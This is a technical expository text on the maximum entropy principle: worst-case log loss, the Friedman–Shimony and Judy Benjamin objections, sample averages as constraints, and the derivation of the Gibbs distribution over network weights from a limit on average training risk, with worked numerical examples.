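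Sakthivadivel (2025), in *The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences*, repeats the usual reply that any other entropy introduces spurious correlations. The 0.35 is an example, since nothing we know about the coins suggests a negative correlation. But nothing suggests independence either, and two coins from the same careless mint might well be positively correlated. Independence is a sensible default because it is simple and because seeing one coin does not change the probabilities for the other, but consistency alone does not require it.

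### The worst case under log loss

A forecaster must announce probabilities $q$ for the next throw of a die and receives a penalty of $-\log q(x)$ if face $x$ comes up. This penalty, the log loss, is small if the forecaster gave the outcome a high probability and infinite if the forecaster gave it probability zero. The forecaster knows only that the die averages 4.5, so the true distribution $P$ could be any member of the set $\Gamma$ of distributions with that average. The problem is to find the forecast whose largest expected loss over $\Gamma$ is smallest.

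Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, credit the answer to Topsøe (1979) and give a short proof. The maximum entropy distribution has the form $p^*(x) = e^{\beta x}/Z$, so

$$-\log p^*(x) = \log Z - \beta x .$$

The expected loss depends on $P$ only through the average of $x$, which is 4.5 for every member of $\Gamma$. So the forecast $p^*$ has the same expected loss whichever member is true. Since $p^*$ is itself a member, that loss is its own entropy, $H(p^*)$ = 1.614. Now take any other forecast $q$ and suppose that the true distribution is $p^*$. The expected loss is then

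$$H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q),$$

which is more than 1.614 because relative entropy is positive for different distributions. Every other forecast therefore has a worst case above 1.614.

The table shows the expected loss of five forecasts for two extreme dice that both average 4.5. The first die lands only on 4 and 5, equally often. The second lands on 1 in 30% of rolls and on 6 in 70%.

| Forecast | Only fours and fives | Only ones and sixes | Worst case |
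|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 |
| Fair die | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 |
| Straight line | 1.505 | 1.942 | 1.942 |
| All the excess on the six | 2.303 | 1.176 | 2.303 |
| Equal shares on 3 to 6 | 1.386 | infinite | infinite |

For either die, some other forecast does better than maximum entropy, but no die with this average can make the maximum entropy forecast do worse than 1.614. The proof assumes nothing about how the die came to average 4.5 and uses no prior over dice, so its premises are much weaker than those of the counting argument. Grünwald and Dawid note that the result also holds for constraints other than fixed averages, as long as the set of allowed distributions is closed and convex (any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed). A limit on average risk satisfies this condition.

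The guarantee depends on the choice of loss. Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss function has its own entropy, and that maximising this entropy gives the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss. For example, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, counted as 1 for the face that came up and 0 for the others. Its entropy is $1 - \sum p^2$. For an average of 4.5, the straight-line distribution maximises this entropy, so the argument that supports the exponential distribution under log loss supports the straight line under the Brier score.

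In *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2025) defend log loss by deriving it from three requirements on a scoring rule. The score should depend only on the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, which excludes the Brier score. Forecasters should get their best expected score only by reporting their actual probabilities. And scoring a forecast in stages should give the same total as scoring it at once. For example, suppose the maximum entropy forecaster sees a six. The forecast gave 75.3% to the high faces (four to six), for a loss of 0.284, and gave the six 46.2% of that, for a loss of 0.773. The sum is 1.057, the same as $-\log 0.347$. Polson and Zantedeschi say their result depends on these requirements and do not claim that other penalties are invalid. A forecaster who loses money in proportion to squared error has no reason to adopt the requirements.

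Grünwald (2008) considered a repeated version of the game, in which a forecaster predicts a whole series of outcomes whose averages meet the constraints. Maximum entropy still has the best worst-case loss per outcome. It is also best for the total loss over the series when the constraints fix one or two averages, but with more than three, other forecasts consistently beat it. This is related to the fact that a random walk in three or more dimensions may never return to its starting point.

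Sakthivadivel's paper connects the principle to ordinary prediction problems, where the known quantity is an expected loss. A predictor is Bayes optimal if it has the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve given the input. Suppose a fixed predictor gives 11 euros for a taxi trip, and we know only that the expected squared error of this prediction is 4. Maximising entropy over the possible fares gives

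$$p(y) \propto e^{-(y-11)^2/8},$$

a Gaussian centred on 11 euros with a standard deviation of 2. In general, the probability of a label falls exponentially with the loss that the prediction would suffer on it. Sakthivadivel proved that, with infinitely many samples, inferring distributions in this way is Bayes optimal if and only if relative entropy measures the error of an inferred distribution. The proof assumes a convex, smooth loss and a unique solution. As with log loss, the choice of how to score distributions does much of the work, so the theorem is weak support for someone who doubts that choice. It also concerns labels for a fixed predictor, whereas a distribution over weights keeps the labels fixed and varies the predictor.

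### Conflict with conditioning

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony (1971) found that the principle conflicts with the rules of probability if we treat the known average as something the learner discovers. Before any report, the learner gives each face 1/6, so the probability of "one or six" is 1/3. After a report that the expected throw is 4.5, it is 0.054 + 0.347 = 0.401. After a report of 2.5, the distribution is the mirror image, and the probability is 0.401 again. For a general multiplier $\beta$,

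$$p_1 + p_6 = \frac{\cosh 2.5\beta}{\cosh 2.5\beta + \cosh 1.5\beta + \cosh 0.5\beta},$$

which is greater than 1/3 unless $\beta = 0$, because $\cosh 2.5\beta$ is then the largest of the three terms.

By the law of total probability, the learner's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities that the possible reports would lead to, weighted by how likely each report is. Here the present probability is 1/3, and every report except 3.5 would raise it. The average can therefore equal 1/3 only if the learner is already certain that the report will be 3.5.

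Defenders can answer that "the expected throw is 4.5" is a statement about probabilities and that no throw of the die can make it true or false. On this view, the learner has no prior probability for it, and the law of total probability doesn't apply. This answer works for a learner who has never thought about such reports, but it is harder to accept for one who knows that a report of either 2.5 or 4.5 is about to arrive. That learner would sell a bet on "one or six" for 0.333 now and buy it back for 0.401 in a minute, losing money whichever report arrives. To avoid the loss, the learner has to start from a distribution that already gives "one or six" a probability of 0.401. The uniform distribution is a reasonable starting point only if the learner doesn't know that a report is coming. This fits how Jaynes used the principle in 1968, to set a prior that Bayes' theorem would then update.

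Giffin (2008) gives a different answer in *Maximum Entropy*, a thesis showing that updating by relative entropy reproduces Bayes' rule when the information is data, so conditioning is a special case of the entropy method. This doesn't resolve Friedman and Shimony's case, where the learner receives an expected value instead of data, but it explains some apparent conflicts as the result of applying information in a different order. Suppose we know that the die averages 4.5 and then learn that the latest throw was even. Conditioning the maximum entropy distribution on this gives a six a probability of 59%. If we instead restrict the faces to two, four and six first and then impose an average of 4.5, the probability of a six is 47%. In the first calculation 4.5 is the average of all throws, and in the second it is the average of the even ones. Giffin argues that users must decide which of these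 they mean.

In "Entropy and Uncertainty" (1986), Teddy Seidenfeld examined when the principle agrees with conditioning. They agree if the prior is uniform and the constraints only make certain events sure or impossible, and Seidenfeld could not extend the agreement much further. For the die, he showed that no exchangeable Bayesian model, meaning one in which the order of the throws is irrelevant, reproduces the maximum entropy predictions when the constraint comes from past throws in the way Jaynes proposed. He also found that the answer depends on how finely the user divides up the possibilities, even when every division satisfies the same constraints. He extended Friedman and Shimony's objection to cover reports that change the odds between two events, the best-known example being a radio message to a lost soldier.

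### The Judy Benjamin problem

*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) uses a character from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during war games in an area divided into friendly Blue territory and Red territory. Each territory contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. The duty officer tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability that she is in its Headquarters area is 3/4. The problem is what probability she should now give to being in Blue territory.

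Most people answer that it should stay at 1/2, since the message concerned only the Red half. Minimising relative entropy gives another answer. Let $r$ be her new probability of being in Red. The relative entropy of her new distribution with respect to the old one splits into two parts:

$$r\log\frac{r}{1/2} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1/2} + r \times 0.131 .$$

The first two terms measure the change in the probabilities of Red and Blue. The number 0.131 is the relative entropy of a 3/4–1/4 split with respect to an even one, and it is multiplied by $r$. Judy can therefore reduce the total from 0.0654 nats at $r = 1/2$ to a minimum of 0.0633 at $r = 0.467$ by believing a little less in Red.

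| Area | Before the message | Minimum relative entropy | Blue kept at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, Second Company | 25% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Red, Headquarters | 25% | 35.1% | 37.5% |
| Blue, both areas | 50% | 53.3% | 50% |

If the officer had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, the probability of Blue would have risen to 58%, and it approaches 2/3 as his figure approaches 1. Van Fraassen remarked that Judy seemed to indulge in wishful thinking, which became stronger as the enemy headquarters became more likely. Any figure other than 1/2 raises the probability of Blue, and 1/2 leaves it unchanged, so Judy could have raised it before turning on the radio, as in the Friedman–Shimony problem.

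Van Fraassen had been sympathetic to the method, and he printed a reply from P. M. Williams in a footnote. Williams considered the case where the officer's figure is exactly 1, so Judy learns that she is not in Red's Second Company area. Ordinary conditioning then removes one of four equally likely areas. Two of the remaining three are in Blue, so the probability that she is in Blue becomes 2/3. If her answer is to vary smoothly with the officer's figure, it has to move away from 1/2 before the figure reaches 1. Van Fraassen thought this might be the beginning of the justification he had asked for.

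But Williams's argument assumes that a figure of 1 does nothing except rule out one of the four areas. Grove (2013), in *Probability Update*, instead conditions on the whole situation, including the message. Judy should ask how likely headquarters was to send this message if she was in Blue and how likely if she was in Red. If the two probabilities are equal, Blue stays at 1/2, and *Updating Probabilities* (2014) reports that Grove's larger space of possibilities leaves each Blue area at 1/4. If headquarters were twice as likely to send the message to a soldier in Blue, the probability of Blue would rise to 2/3. Van Fraassen's version of the problem doesn't give these likelihoods, and the entropy method produces an answer without them.

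Changing the distance also gives the intuitive answer, that Blue stays at 1/2. If we reverse the order and minimise the relative entropy of the old distribution with respect to the new one, the divergence within Red is weighted by Judy's old probability for Red, which is fixed at 1/2. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* reaches the same result with Jeffrey's rule, which assigns new probabilities to a set of exclusive possibilities and leaves the proportions within each one unchanged. The paper also gives a distance function that supports this use of the rule. In an earlier talk, Douven and Romeijn (2009) worried that the distance-minimising rules in the debate each gave Judy a different probability for Red, with no principled way to choose among them.

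*The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* defends the entropy answer and argues that its opponents misapply assumptions about independence. Anubav Vasudevan suggests that the entropy answer is a form of "epistemic charity", in which Judy assumes that the report leaves out nothing relevant. McCutcheon (2019) discusses this suggestion in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* and adds a new example that favours the rival distance. Judy's assumption is reasonable if the duty officer is a careful informant, but if she knows more about him, she should use what she knows.

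### Sample averages as expected values

In practice the learner has only data, so it computes an average and sets the expected value equal to that average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, called the step from data to constraint a constraint rule. He argued that Jaynes's justification of the usual rule was unsatisfactory and that other rules lead to very different probabilities.

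The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the sample average, regardless of the number of throws. An average of 4.5 is fairly unusual for ten throws of a fair die, at 1.9 standard deviations from 3.5, and practically impossible for 1,000 throws, but the rule gives the same distribution in both cases. An alternative is to require only that the expected value lie within two standard errors of the sample average, using a fair die's standard deviation of 1.71. With ten throws, the allowed range includes 3.5, so the maximum entropy distribution is uniform and a six has a probability of 16.7%. That probability rises to 27.6% with 100 throws and 32.4% with 1,000, and it approaches the usual rule's 34.7% as the number of throws grows.

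Porta Mana (2009), in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, compared the usual maximum entropy rule with Bayesian models in fifteen dice problems. If one throw averages 5, that throw was a five, but the maximum entropy distribution gives the other faces positive probabilities. If six throws average 6, they were all sixes, and the maximum entropy distribution makes a six certain on the next throw as well. Someone who knows dice would be surprised by the six sixes but not certain of another. Porta Mana found the predictions for a new throw too extreme even after twelve throws, and reasonable only for large numbers of throws. He also noted that the rigorous proofs behind the counting argument cover only throws that contributed to the average, whereas a forecaster needs to predict new ones.

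Even with many throws, the answer depends on the prior over dice. In one of Porta Mana's models, the probability of a face on a new throw depends only on the number of throws and on how often that face has come up. When the model's parameter is large and the number of throws is larger still, the model's predictions approach the distribution that maximises the Burg entropy, $\sum \log p_i$. For an average of 4.5, that distribution gives a six a probability of 39.2%, compared with 34.7% under Shannon's entropy.

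Another of his models does reproduce the Shannon answer. Its prior density over dice is roughly proportional to $e^{L H(p)}$, where $L$ is a parameter, and it matches maximum entropy when $L$ is large and the number of throws is much larger. But a large $L$ also puts nearly all the prior probability on dice that are close to fair. With $L = 50$, the prior for the long-run average has mean 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.24, so 4.5 is about four standard deviations away. This illustrates Friedman and Shimony's result that the closer a Bayesian comes to maximum entropy predictions, the more strongly that Bayesian must have expected an average of 3.5. In *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, Porta Mana (2017) later treated the principle as an approximation to Bayesian models of this kind.

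### From dice to weights

These arguments apply differently to a distribution over a network's weights than to a die. Uffink's objection is somewhat weaker, because the learner can compute the training risk $L(w)$ of any hypothesis exactly, so a limit such as $E_q[L] \le \tau$ involves no estimated average. However, the learner chooses $\tau$, and if the purpose is to limit the average true risk, the difference between sample and source matters again.

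For weights, the counting argument is a thought experiment. If we drew many batches of weight settings at random from the reference measure and kept only the rare batches whose average training risk is within the limit, nearly all of those batches would look like samples from the maximum entropy distribution. This is true, but nobody observes such batches, so no observed frequencies can test the prediction in the way that Wolf's dice throws could. The argument supports the principle only to the extent that the reference measure is a sensible one to draw from.

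The worst-case argument still gives a guarantee, but it concerns guessing weights. If an opponent draws $w$ from any distribution that respects the limit on average training risk, the maximum entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case log loss for guessing $w$. Practitioners usually care about predicting labels, and the guarantee doesn't extend to labels because very different weights can make the same predictions.

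Consistency is an argument for maximising entropy by default. A learner with no information about how two weights are related can treat them as independent until the training risk links them, and under Shore and Johnson's axioms, minimising relative entropy does this. *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2013) describes a stronger position, held by some philosophers, on which rational beliefs must be probabilities, must fit the evidence about physical probabilities, and must otherwise equivocate between the possibilities. On this view, maximising entropy is a rule of rationality. But conditioning has at least as strong a claim to be one, and Friedman and Shimony's die example shows that a learner who expects reports of averages cannot always both condition and maximise entropy.

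## From a limit on risk to the Gibbs distribution

For a distribution over weights, the calculation is nearly the same as for Jaynes's die. The training risk $L(w)$ replaces the number of spots, and an upper limit τ replaces the known average. The solution is again an exponential, the Gibbs distribution.

### The constrained problem

Suppose first that the learner has a finite list of hypotheses. It looks for the distribution $q$ that solves

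$$\max_q\; -\sum_w q(w)\log q(w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_w q(w)L(w) \le \tau, \qquad \sum_w q(w) = 1 .$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers combines the entropy and the two conditions in one function, with a multiplier $\beta$ for the limit on risk and $\alpha$ for the sum of the probabilities:

$$J = -\sum_w q(w)\log q(w) - \beta\Big(\sum_w q(w)L(w) - \tau\Big) + \alpha\Big(\sum_w q(w) - 1\Big).$$

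Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(w)$ to zero gives

$$-\log q(w) - 1 - \beta L(w) + \alpha = 0 .$$

So $q(w)$ is a constant times $e^{-\beta L(w)}$, and the constant has to make the probabilities add up to one. Writing $\lambda = 1/\beta$, the solution is

$$q^*(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\big(-L(w)/\lambda\big), \qquad Z = \sum_w \exp\!\big(-L(w)/\lambda\big).$$

For continuous weights, integrals replace the sums and $q^*$ is a density.

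Minimising the penalised objective $E_q[L] - \lambda H(q)$ gives the same solution. For any probability distribution, the α term in $J$ is zero and the τ term is constant, so maximising $J$ means maximising $H(q) - E_q[L]/\lambda$. Multiplying by $-\lambda$ turns this into minimising the penalised objective. A learner can therefore set a limit τ and work out λ or, as De Mathelin and colleagues do, choose λ and accept the resulting average risk.

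### Proof of optimality

A zero derivative only identifies a candidate. To show that no other distribution does better, take the logarithm of the Gibbs formula and solve for the risk:

$$L(w) = -\lambda\log q^*(w) - \lambda\log Z .$$

Now average both sides under any distribution $q$ and subtract $\lambda H(q)$, which is the same as adding $\lambda E_q[\log q]$. The two logarithms combine into a relative entropy:

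$$E_q[L] - \lambda H(q) = -\lambda\log Z + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*) .$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$. The second is zero if $q = q^*$ and positive otherwise. So the Gibbs distribution is the only minimiser, and any other $q$ raises the objective by λ times its relative entropy with respect to $q^*$. Perlaza and colleagues prove existence and uniqueness for general reference measures, provided $Z$ is finite.

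The identity settles the constrained problem too. Let τ be the average risk of $q^*$ itself. Writing the identity once for $q$ and once for $q^*$ and subtracting gives

$$H(q^*) - H(q) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*) + \frac{\tau - E_q[L]}{\lambda} .$$

If $q$ satisfies the risk limit, both terms on the right are nonnegative, so $q$ can't have more entropy than $q^*$. Any shortfall in its entropy comes from differing from the Gibbs distribution and from leaving some of the allowed risk unused.

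We can also reverse the problem and minimize average risk among distributions that are spread out enough. Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026), in *Decentralized Machine Learning with Centralized Performance Guarantees via Gibbs Algorithms*, consider this version with an upper limit on the relative entropy with respect to a reference measure. For a finite list and a uniform reference, this is equivalent to a lower limit on entropy. The solution is again the Gibbs distribution, with λ chosen so that its relative entropy equals the upper limit.

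### Four hypotheses

Take four hypotheses with training risks of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, and set λ = 0.1.

| Hypothesis | Training risk | exp(−L/λ) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.6065 | 58.8% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.3679 | 35.7% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.0498 | 4.8% |
| D | 0.50 | 0.0067 | 0.7% |

The third column adds up to $Z$ = 1.0309, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the probabilities. The average risk is 0.0829, compared with 0.2375 for the uniform distribution. The entropy is 0.859 nats out of a possible 1.386.

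The next table compares this distribution with five others.

| Distribution | Average risk | Entropy (nats) | Objective, λ = 0.1 | KL from Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs | 0.0829 | 0.859 | −0.0030 | 0 |
| A and B equally | 0.0750 | 0.693 | 0.0057 | 0.087 |
| A, B and C equally | 0.1500 | 1.099 | 0.0401 | 0.432 |
| All on A | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.530 |
| 92.7% on A, 7.3% on D | 0.0829 | 0.261 | 0.0567 | 0.598 |
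| Uniform | 0.2375 | 1.386 | 0.0989 | 1.019 |

In every row the objective equals −0.0030 plus a tenth of the last column, up to rounding, as the identity requires. If the limit is τ = 0.0829, the uniform distribution and the equal split among A, B and C have more entropy than the Gibbs distribution but exceed the limit. Gibbs has the most entropy of the four distributions within the limit. The mixture of A and D has the same average risk as Gibbs, so the entire 0.598-nat difference in their entropies is relative entropy. The equal split between A and B has 0.166 nats less entropy than Gibbs, of which 0.087 is relative entropy and 0.079 is due to its average risk being below the limit.

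The low average risk comes entirely from the constraint, because entropy doesn't depend on which hypotheses are good. If we reverse the Gibbs probabilities, so that D gets 58.8% and A gets 0.7%, the entropy is still 0.859, but the average risk is 0.406, worse than picking a hypothesis at random. *Maximum entropy discrimination* (Jaakkola, Meila and Jebara, 1999) makes this point about a related method for training classifiers. Maximising entropy only selects among the distributions whose average risk is low enough to satisfy the constraint, so it is no reason to expect accurate predictions.

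The exponential form depends on which measure of spread the learner uses. *Analysis of the Relative Entropy Asymmetry* (Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues, 2023) swaps the two distributions in the penalty, using $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,q)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$. For a uniform reference $m$, the solution is proportional to $1/(b + L(w))$, where the constant $b$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With the same four risks and λ = 0.1, $b$ is −0.0078 and the probabilities are 59.2%, 27.1%, 8.6% and 5.1%. Hypothesis A has about the same probability as under Gibbs, but D has roughly eight times as much, because a reciprocal falls far more slowly than an exponential.

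### How the limit fixes λ

The derivative of the Gibbs distribution's average risk with respect to $\beta = 1/\lambda$ is minus the variance of the risk under $q^*$. The average risk therefore strictly increases with $\lambda$, unless all hypotheses have the same risk. In the example, it approaches 0.05, the risk of A, as $\lambda \to 0$ and the uniform average of 0.2375 as $\lambda \to \infty$. Each $\tau$ strictly between these two limits corresponds to exactly one $\lambda$.

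In general, that λ has to be found by numerical search, which is easy when the list is short. If the learner sets τ = 0.10, then λ = 0.1 gives an average risk of 0.083, which is too low, and λ = 0.2 gives 0.123, which is too high. At λ = 0.1405 the average risk is 0.100. The probabilities are then 52.4%, 36.7%, 8.8% and 2.1%, with an entropy of 1.003 nats.

If τ is 0.2375 or more, the uniform distribution satisfies the limit and is the solution, because no distribution has more entropy. The multiplier β is then zero, which corresponds to no finite λ. If τ is 0.05, all the probability must be on A, and the Gibbs distribution only approaches this as λ shrinks to zero. If τ is below 0.05, the problem has no solution, because the average risk can't be lower than the smallest individual risk.

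Only an upper limit makes sense as a constraint on average risk. A learner who required an average risk of exactly 0.30 would get a negative multiplier, and probability would rise with risk, from 17% for A to 39% for D. In Jaynes's die problem, the average can be fixed exactly because 4.5 is no better or worse than 2.5.

### Unbounded weights

With a finite list of hypotheses, $Z$ is always finite. With continuous weights it may not be, and the taxi problem is an example. The training risk on the three night trips depends only on the sum $s = w_1 + w_2$:

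$$L(w) = \frac{14s^2 - 56s + 59}{3} .$$

Raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by any equal amount leaves the risk unchanged. The exponential therefore doesn't decay in that direction, so its integral over the plane is infinite and no Gibbs distribution exists for any λ. In the constrained form, the learner can keep the average risk at, say, 1.1 while spreading the difference $w_1 - w_2$ over an ever wider range, so the entropy grows without limit and has no maximum.

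Any bounded loss causes the same problem. Under 0–1 loss, which counts an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the training risk never exceeds 1. So $\exp(-L/\lambda)$ is at least $\exp(-1/\lambda)$ everywhere, and its integral over an unbounded weight space is infinite. Confining the weights to a finite region avoids this, as does measuring spread against a reference probability distribution. Perlaza and colleagues show that with such a reference a solution exists for every positive λ.

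### A limit on every hypothesis

A limit on average risk allows some probability on hypotheses whose own risk exceeds the limit. At τ = 0.10, the Gibbs distribution gives a combined 11% to C and D, whose risks are 0.30 and 0.50. A stricter learner could require every hypothesis with positive probability to have a training risk of at most τ. Maximising entropy then gives the uniform distribution over the hypotheses that pass, so A and B get 50% each. The average risk is 0.075 and the entropy is 0.693 nats, compared with 1.003 under the average limit. The maximum entropy can never be higher under the stricter limit, because any distribution that satisfies it also satisfies the average limit.

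De Mathelin and colleagues describe a goal close to the strict version. If a user will only deploy models with an accuracy above 99%, the consistent hypotheses are those with a training risk of at most 0.01 under 0–1 loss, and the goal is to sample from all of them. A hypothesis with a risk of 0.0101 then has zero probability, while one with a risk of 0.0099 is as probable as one with zero risk.

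In a large network the two versions may differ less than they do with four hypotheses. Suppose, as a simple model, that the network has 1,000 weights and $L(w)$ is the sum of their squares. Under the strict limit, 99% of the allowed volume has a risk above 0.99τ, since nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Under the average limit, the risk of a random draw has a mean of τ and a standard deviation of 4.5% of τ. A draw from either distribution is therefore likely to have a risk close to τ, even though much better hypotheses exist.

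The average version is more practical because the learner can estimate an average from samples. It draws some settings of the weights from $q$, computes their risks, and adjusts $q$ to reduce the objective. Computing $L(w)$ for one setting is routine, but de Mathelin and colleagues point out that nobody can do it for the infinitely many settings of a neural network. They add that working out the boundary of the consistent set is generally intractable because the loss is a complicated, non-linear function of the weights.

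### Earlier work on distributions over networks

The idea of keeping a population of networks is older than the maximum entropy version. In *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, Denker and Wittner (1988) imagined a very large number of copies of one network, each with different weights. Learning discards the copies that disagree with the training examples, which is the strict version with τ = 0. They scored how often and how badly each copy disagreed, and said that discarding copies outright is right only if the training set is completely reliable.

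They also counted how many examples this takes. For inputs of $N$ bits and a yes-or-no output, there are $2^{2^N}$ possible functions, and an example can be expected to rule out at most half of those that remain. With three-bit inputs there are 256 functions, so a network that can compute all of them needs eight examples, which are all the possible inputs, and nothing remains to predict. A network that can compute only $2^{S_0}$ functions needs about $S_0$ examples. Denker and Wittner called $S_0$ the network's initial entropy. It is an entropy over functions, so unlike weight entropy it doesn't grow when many settings of the weights compute the same function.

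A year later, Levin, Tishby and Solla (1989), in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks*, derived the exponential weighting of the Gibbs distribution over networks without maximising entropy. They required that the network with the least total error also make the training data most probable. Errors on independent examples add, while the examples' probabilities multiply, and the exponential function turns sums into products. So the probability of an example given the weights falls exponentially with the error on it, and the probability of the weights given the examples has the Gibbs form.

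Bermudez and colleagues use the same property for organisations that can't share their data. Each organisation computes its Gibbs distribution and passes it to the next, which uses it as the reference measure for its own. Because the exponents add, the last distribution is the same as the one computed from all the data together, provided each organisation's λ is inversely proportional to its number of examples.

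The derivation from maximum entropy is due to Griff Bilbro and David Van den Bout of North Carolina State University. In *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory* (1992), they fixed the average training error, maximised entropy relative to a prior estimate of the weights, and obtained the Gibbs density with two Lagrange multipliers, much as above. They presented this as a way to get the results of Levin, Tishby and Solla without statistical mechanics. In *Learning Theory and Experiments with Competitive Networks*, they applied the principle to the data instead, so that maximum entropy gives the probability of an example given the weights and Bayes' rule gives the distribution over weights.

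Maximum entropy discrimination uses different constraints. Jaakkola and colleagues consider examples $x_t$ with labels $y_t$ of +1 or −1 and a function $f_w(x)$ whose sign is the predicted label. They look for the distribution with the most entropy that satisfies

$$E_q\big[\,y_t\, f_w(x_t)\,\big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for every example } t,$$

where $\gamma > 0$ is the margin by which the average output must be on the right side. Each example gets its own multiplier instead of one λ for all of them. Only a few turn out to be non-zero, because satisfying the constraints for the hardest examples usually satisfies the rest. With an average limit on risk, good results on many examples can make up for a bad error on one. Here they can't.

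These constraints restrict the individual hypotheses much less, though, because they apply only to the averaged predictor, whose output is the average of $f_w(x_t)$ over $q$. Suppose the model has one weight, $f_w(x) = wx$, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and there is a single example with $x = 2$, $y = +1$ and a margin of 1. The average of $2w$ must be at least 1, and the closest distribution to the prior that achieves this is a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The averaged predictor classifies the example correctly, but 31% of the hypotheses drawn from this distribution have a negative $w$ and misclassify it.

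With a linear $f$ and a Gaussian prior, the data move the centre of the distribution but don't change its width, however many examples there are. Jaakkola and colleagues show that this case is nearly equivalent to the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. But because the width comes entirely from the prior, it doesn't reflect where the data leave the weights undetermined. A limit on average squared error does affect the width, because a wider distribution includes more hypotheses that fit badly.

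### Is a risk limit information?

A limit on average training risk is testable in Jaynes's sense, but it is less clear that the limit counts as information. The feature averages in Balsubramani's account come from observed data. Here the average is over weights, nobody has observed a sample of weights, and the learner chooses the limit τ as a tolerance.

No observation of a network's weights could contradict τ = 0.10 in the way that Wolf's counts contradicted the distribution based on the average throw alone. The learner can measure how well the resulting distribution predicts new data, but a poor result would be evidence that this value of τ is not useful, rather than that it is false.

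Bilbro and Van den Bout interpreted the average as something observable. If many networks are trained from random starting weights until each reaches a given training error, the trained networks have some real distribution, which depends on details of the training procedure. The maximum entropy density is an estimate of that distribution made without accounting for those details. The estimate could be wrong, so they tested it by training a network of 20 neurons 5,000 times on 40 data points. The neurons acted as representative points for data between 0 and 1, and the error was the distance to the nearest neuron. For target errors of 0.01 and 0.02 on the training points, the theory predicted errors of about 0.017 and 0.021 on the full distribution, and they called the agreement qualitatively correct. The experiment supports the risk constraint only indirectly, because their numerical procedure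 set the multiplier from an average over possible data points, not over weights.

*Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) likewise treats the Gibbs distribution as the outcome of training with random noise. These claims describe what a training procedure does, so $q$ needs another interpretation if it is to express the learner's own uncertainty.

De Mathelin and colleagues offer one when they describe the objective as a maximum entropy problem under "partial information about the optimal weight". On this reading there is a best hypothesis, the learner doesn't know which it is, and $q$ describes the learner's beliefs about it. The limit means that the learner expects the best hypothesis to have a training risk of at most τ. This is the same kind of statement as "the expected throw is 4.5", and the learner sometimes has grounds for it. Suppose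 it knows from the taxi company that fares scatter around the correct formula with a variance of 1.5. The correct weights will then have a training risk of about 1.5 on any large sample, so τ = 1.5 is information about the world. With 1,000 trips and Gaussian scatter, the standard deviation of that risk is only 0.07.

For linear predictors, this choice agrees with Bayes' rule. If the predictor has $d$ weights that the data determine and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the lowest training risk is on average $\sigma^2(1 - d/n)$, because the best-fitting weights fit some of the noise. The Gibbs distribution's average risk is $\lambda d/2$ above that minimum. The total equals $\sigma^2$ when $\lambda = 2\sigma^2/n$, which is the value Bayes' rule gives for Gaussian noise.

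Users of neural networks seldom know the noise level, and they cannot infer it from the training risk, because a large network can often reach a training risk near zero whatever the noise. They usually choose τ, or more often λ, for other reasons. The maximum entropy argument then has a smaller role than in Jaynes's physics. It supports choosing the most spread-out distribution for a tolerance the user has already set, but it gives no reason to limit the average risk rather than the risk of every hypothesis. A user who needs 99% accuracy from every deployed model needs a limit on every hypothesis, and the Gibbs distribution is a convenient substitute for that.

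## What the trade-off parameter does

A user who sets λ directly, without first choosing a limit τ, needs to know how much average risk and entropy will result. At the optimum, λ is the rate at which average training risk rises with entropy, so with λ = 0.1 the learner accepts up to 0.1 of additional risk for an additional nat of entropy.

### The price of a nat

The Gibbs distribution gives hypothesis $w$ the probability $e^{-\beta L(w)}/Z$, where $\beta = 1/\lambda$. Let $R$ be its average training risk and $H$ its entropy. Averaging minus the logarithm of that probability gives $H = \beta R + \log Z$, and differentiating $\log Z$ gives $R = -\,d\log Z/d\beta$. A second differentiation gives

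$$\frac{dR}{d\beta} = -\big(E[L^2] - E[L]^2\big) = -\mathrm{Var}(L),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(L)$ is the variance of the training risk over hypotheses drawn from the Gibbs distribution. In the derivative of $H$, the term $R$ from the product cancels the $-R$ from $\log Z$, which leaves $dH/d\beta = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L)$. Since $d\beta/d\lambda = -1/\lambda^2$,

$$\frac{dR}{d\lambda} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\lambda^2}, \qquad \frac{dH}{d\lambda} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\lambda^3}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dH} = \lambda .$$

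Average risk and weight entropy both rise with λ unless every hypothesis has the same risk. *A Unified Framework for Training-Dataset Aggregation and Exact Machine Unlearning* (Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a general reference measure, where relative entropy falls as λ rises.

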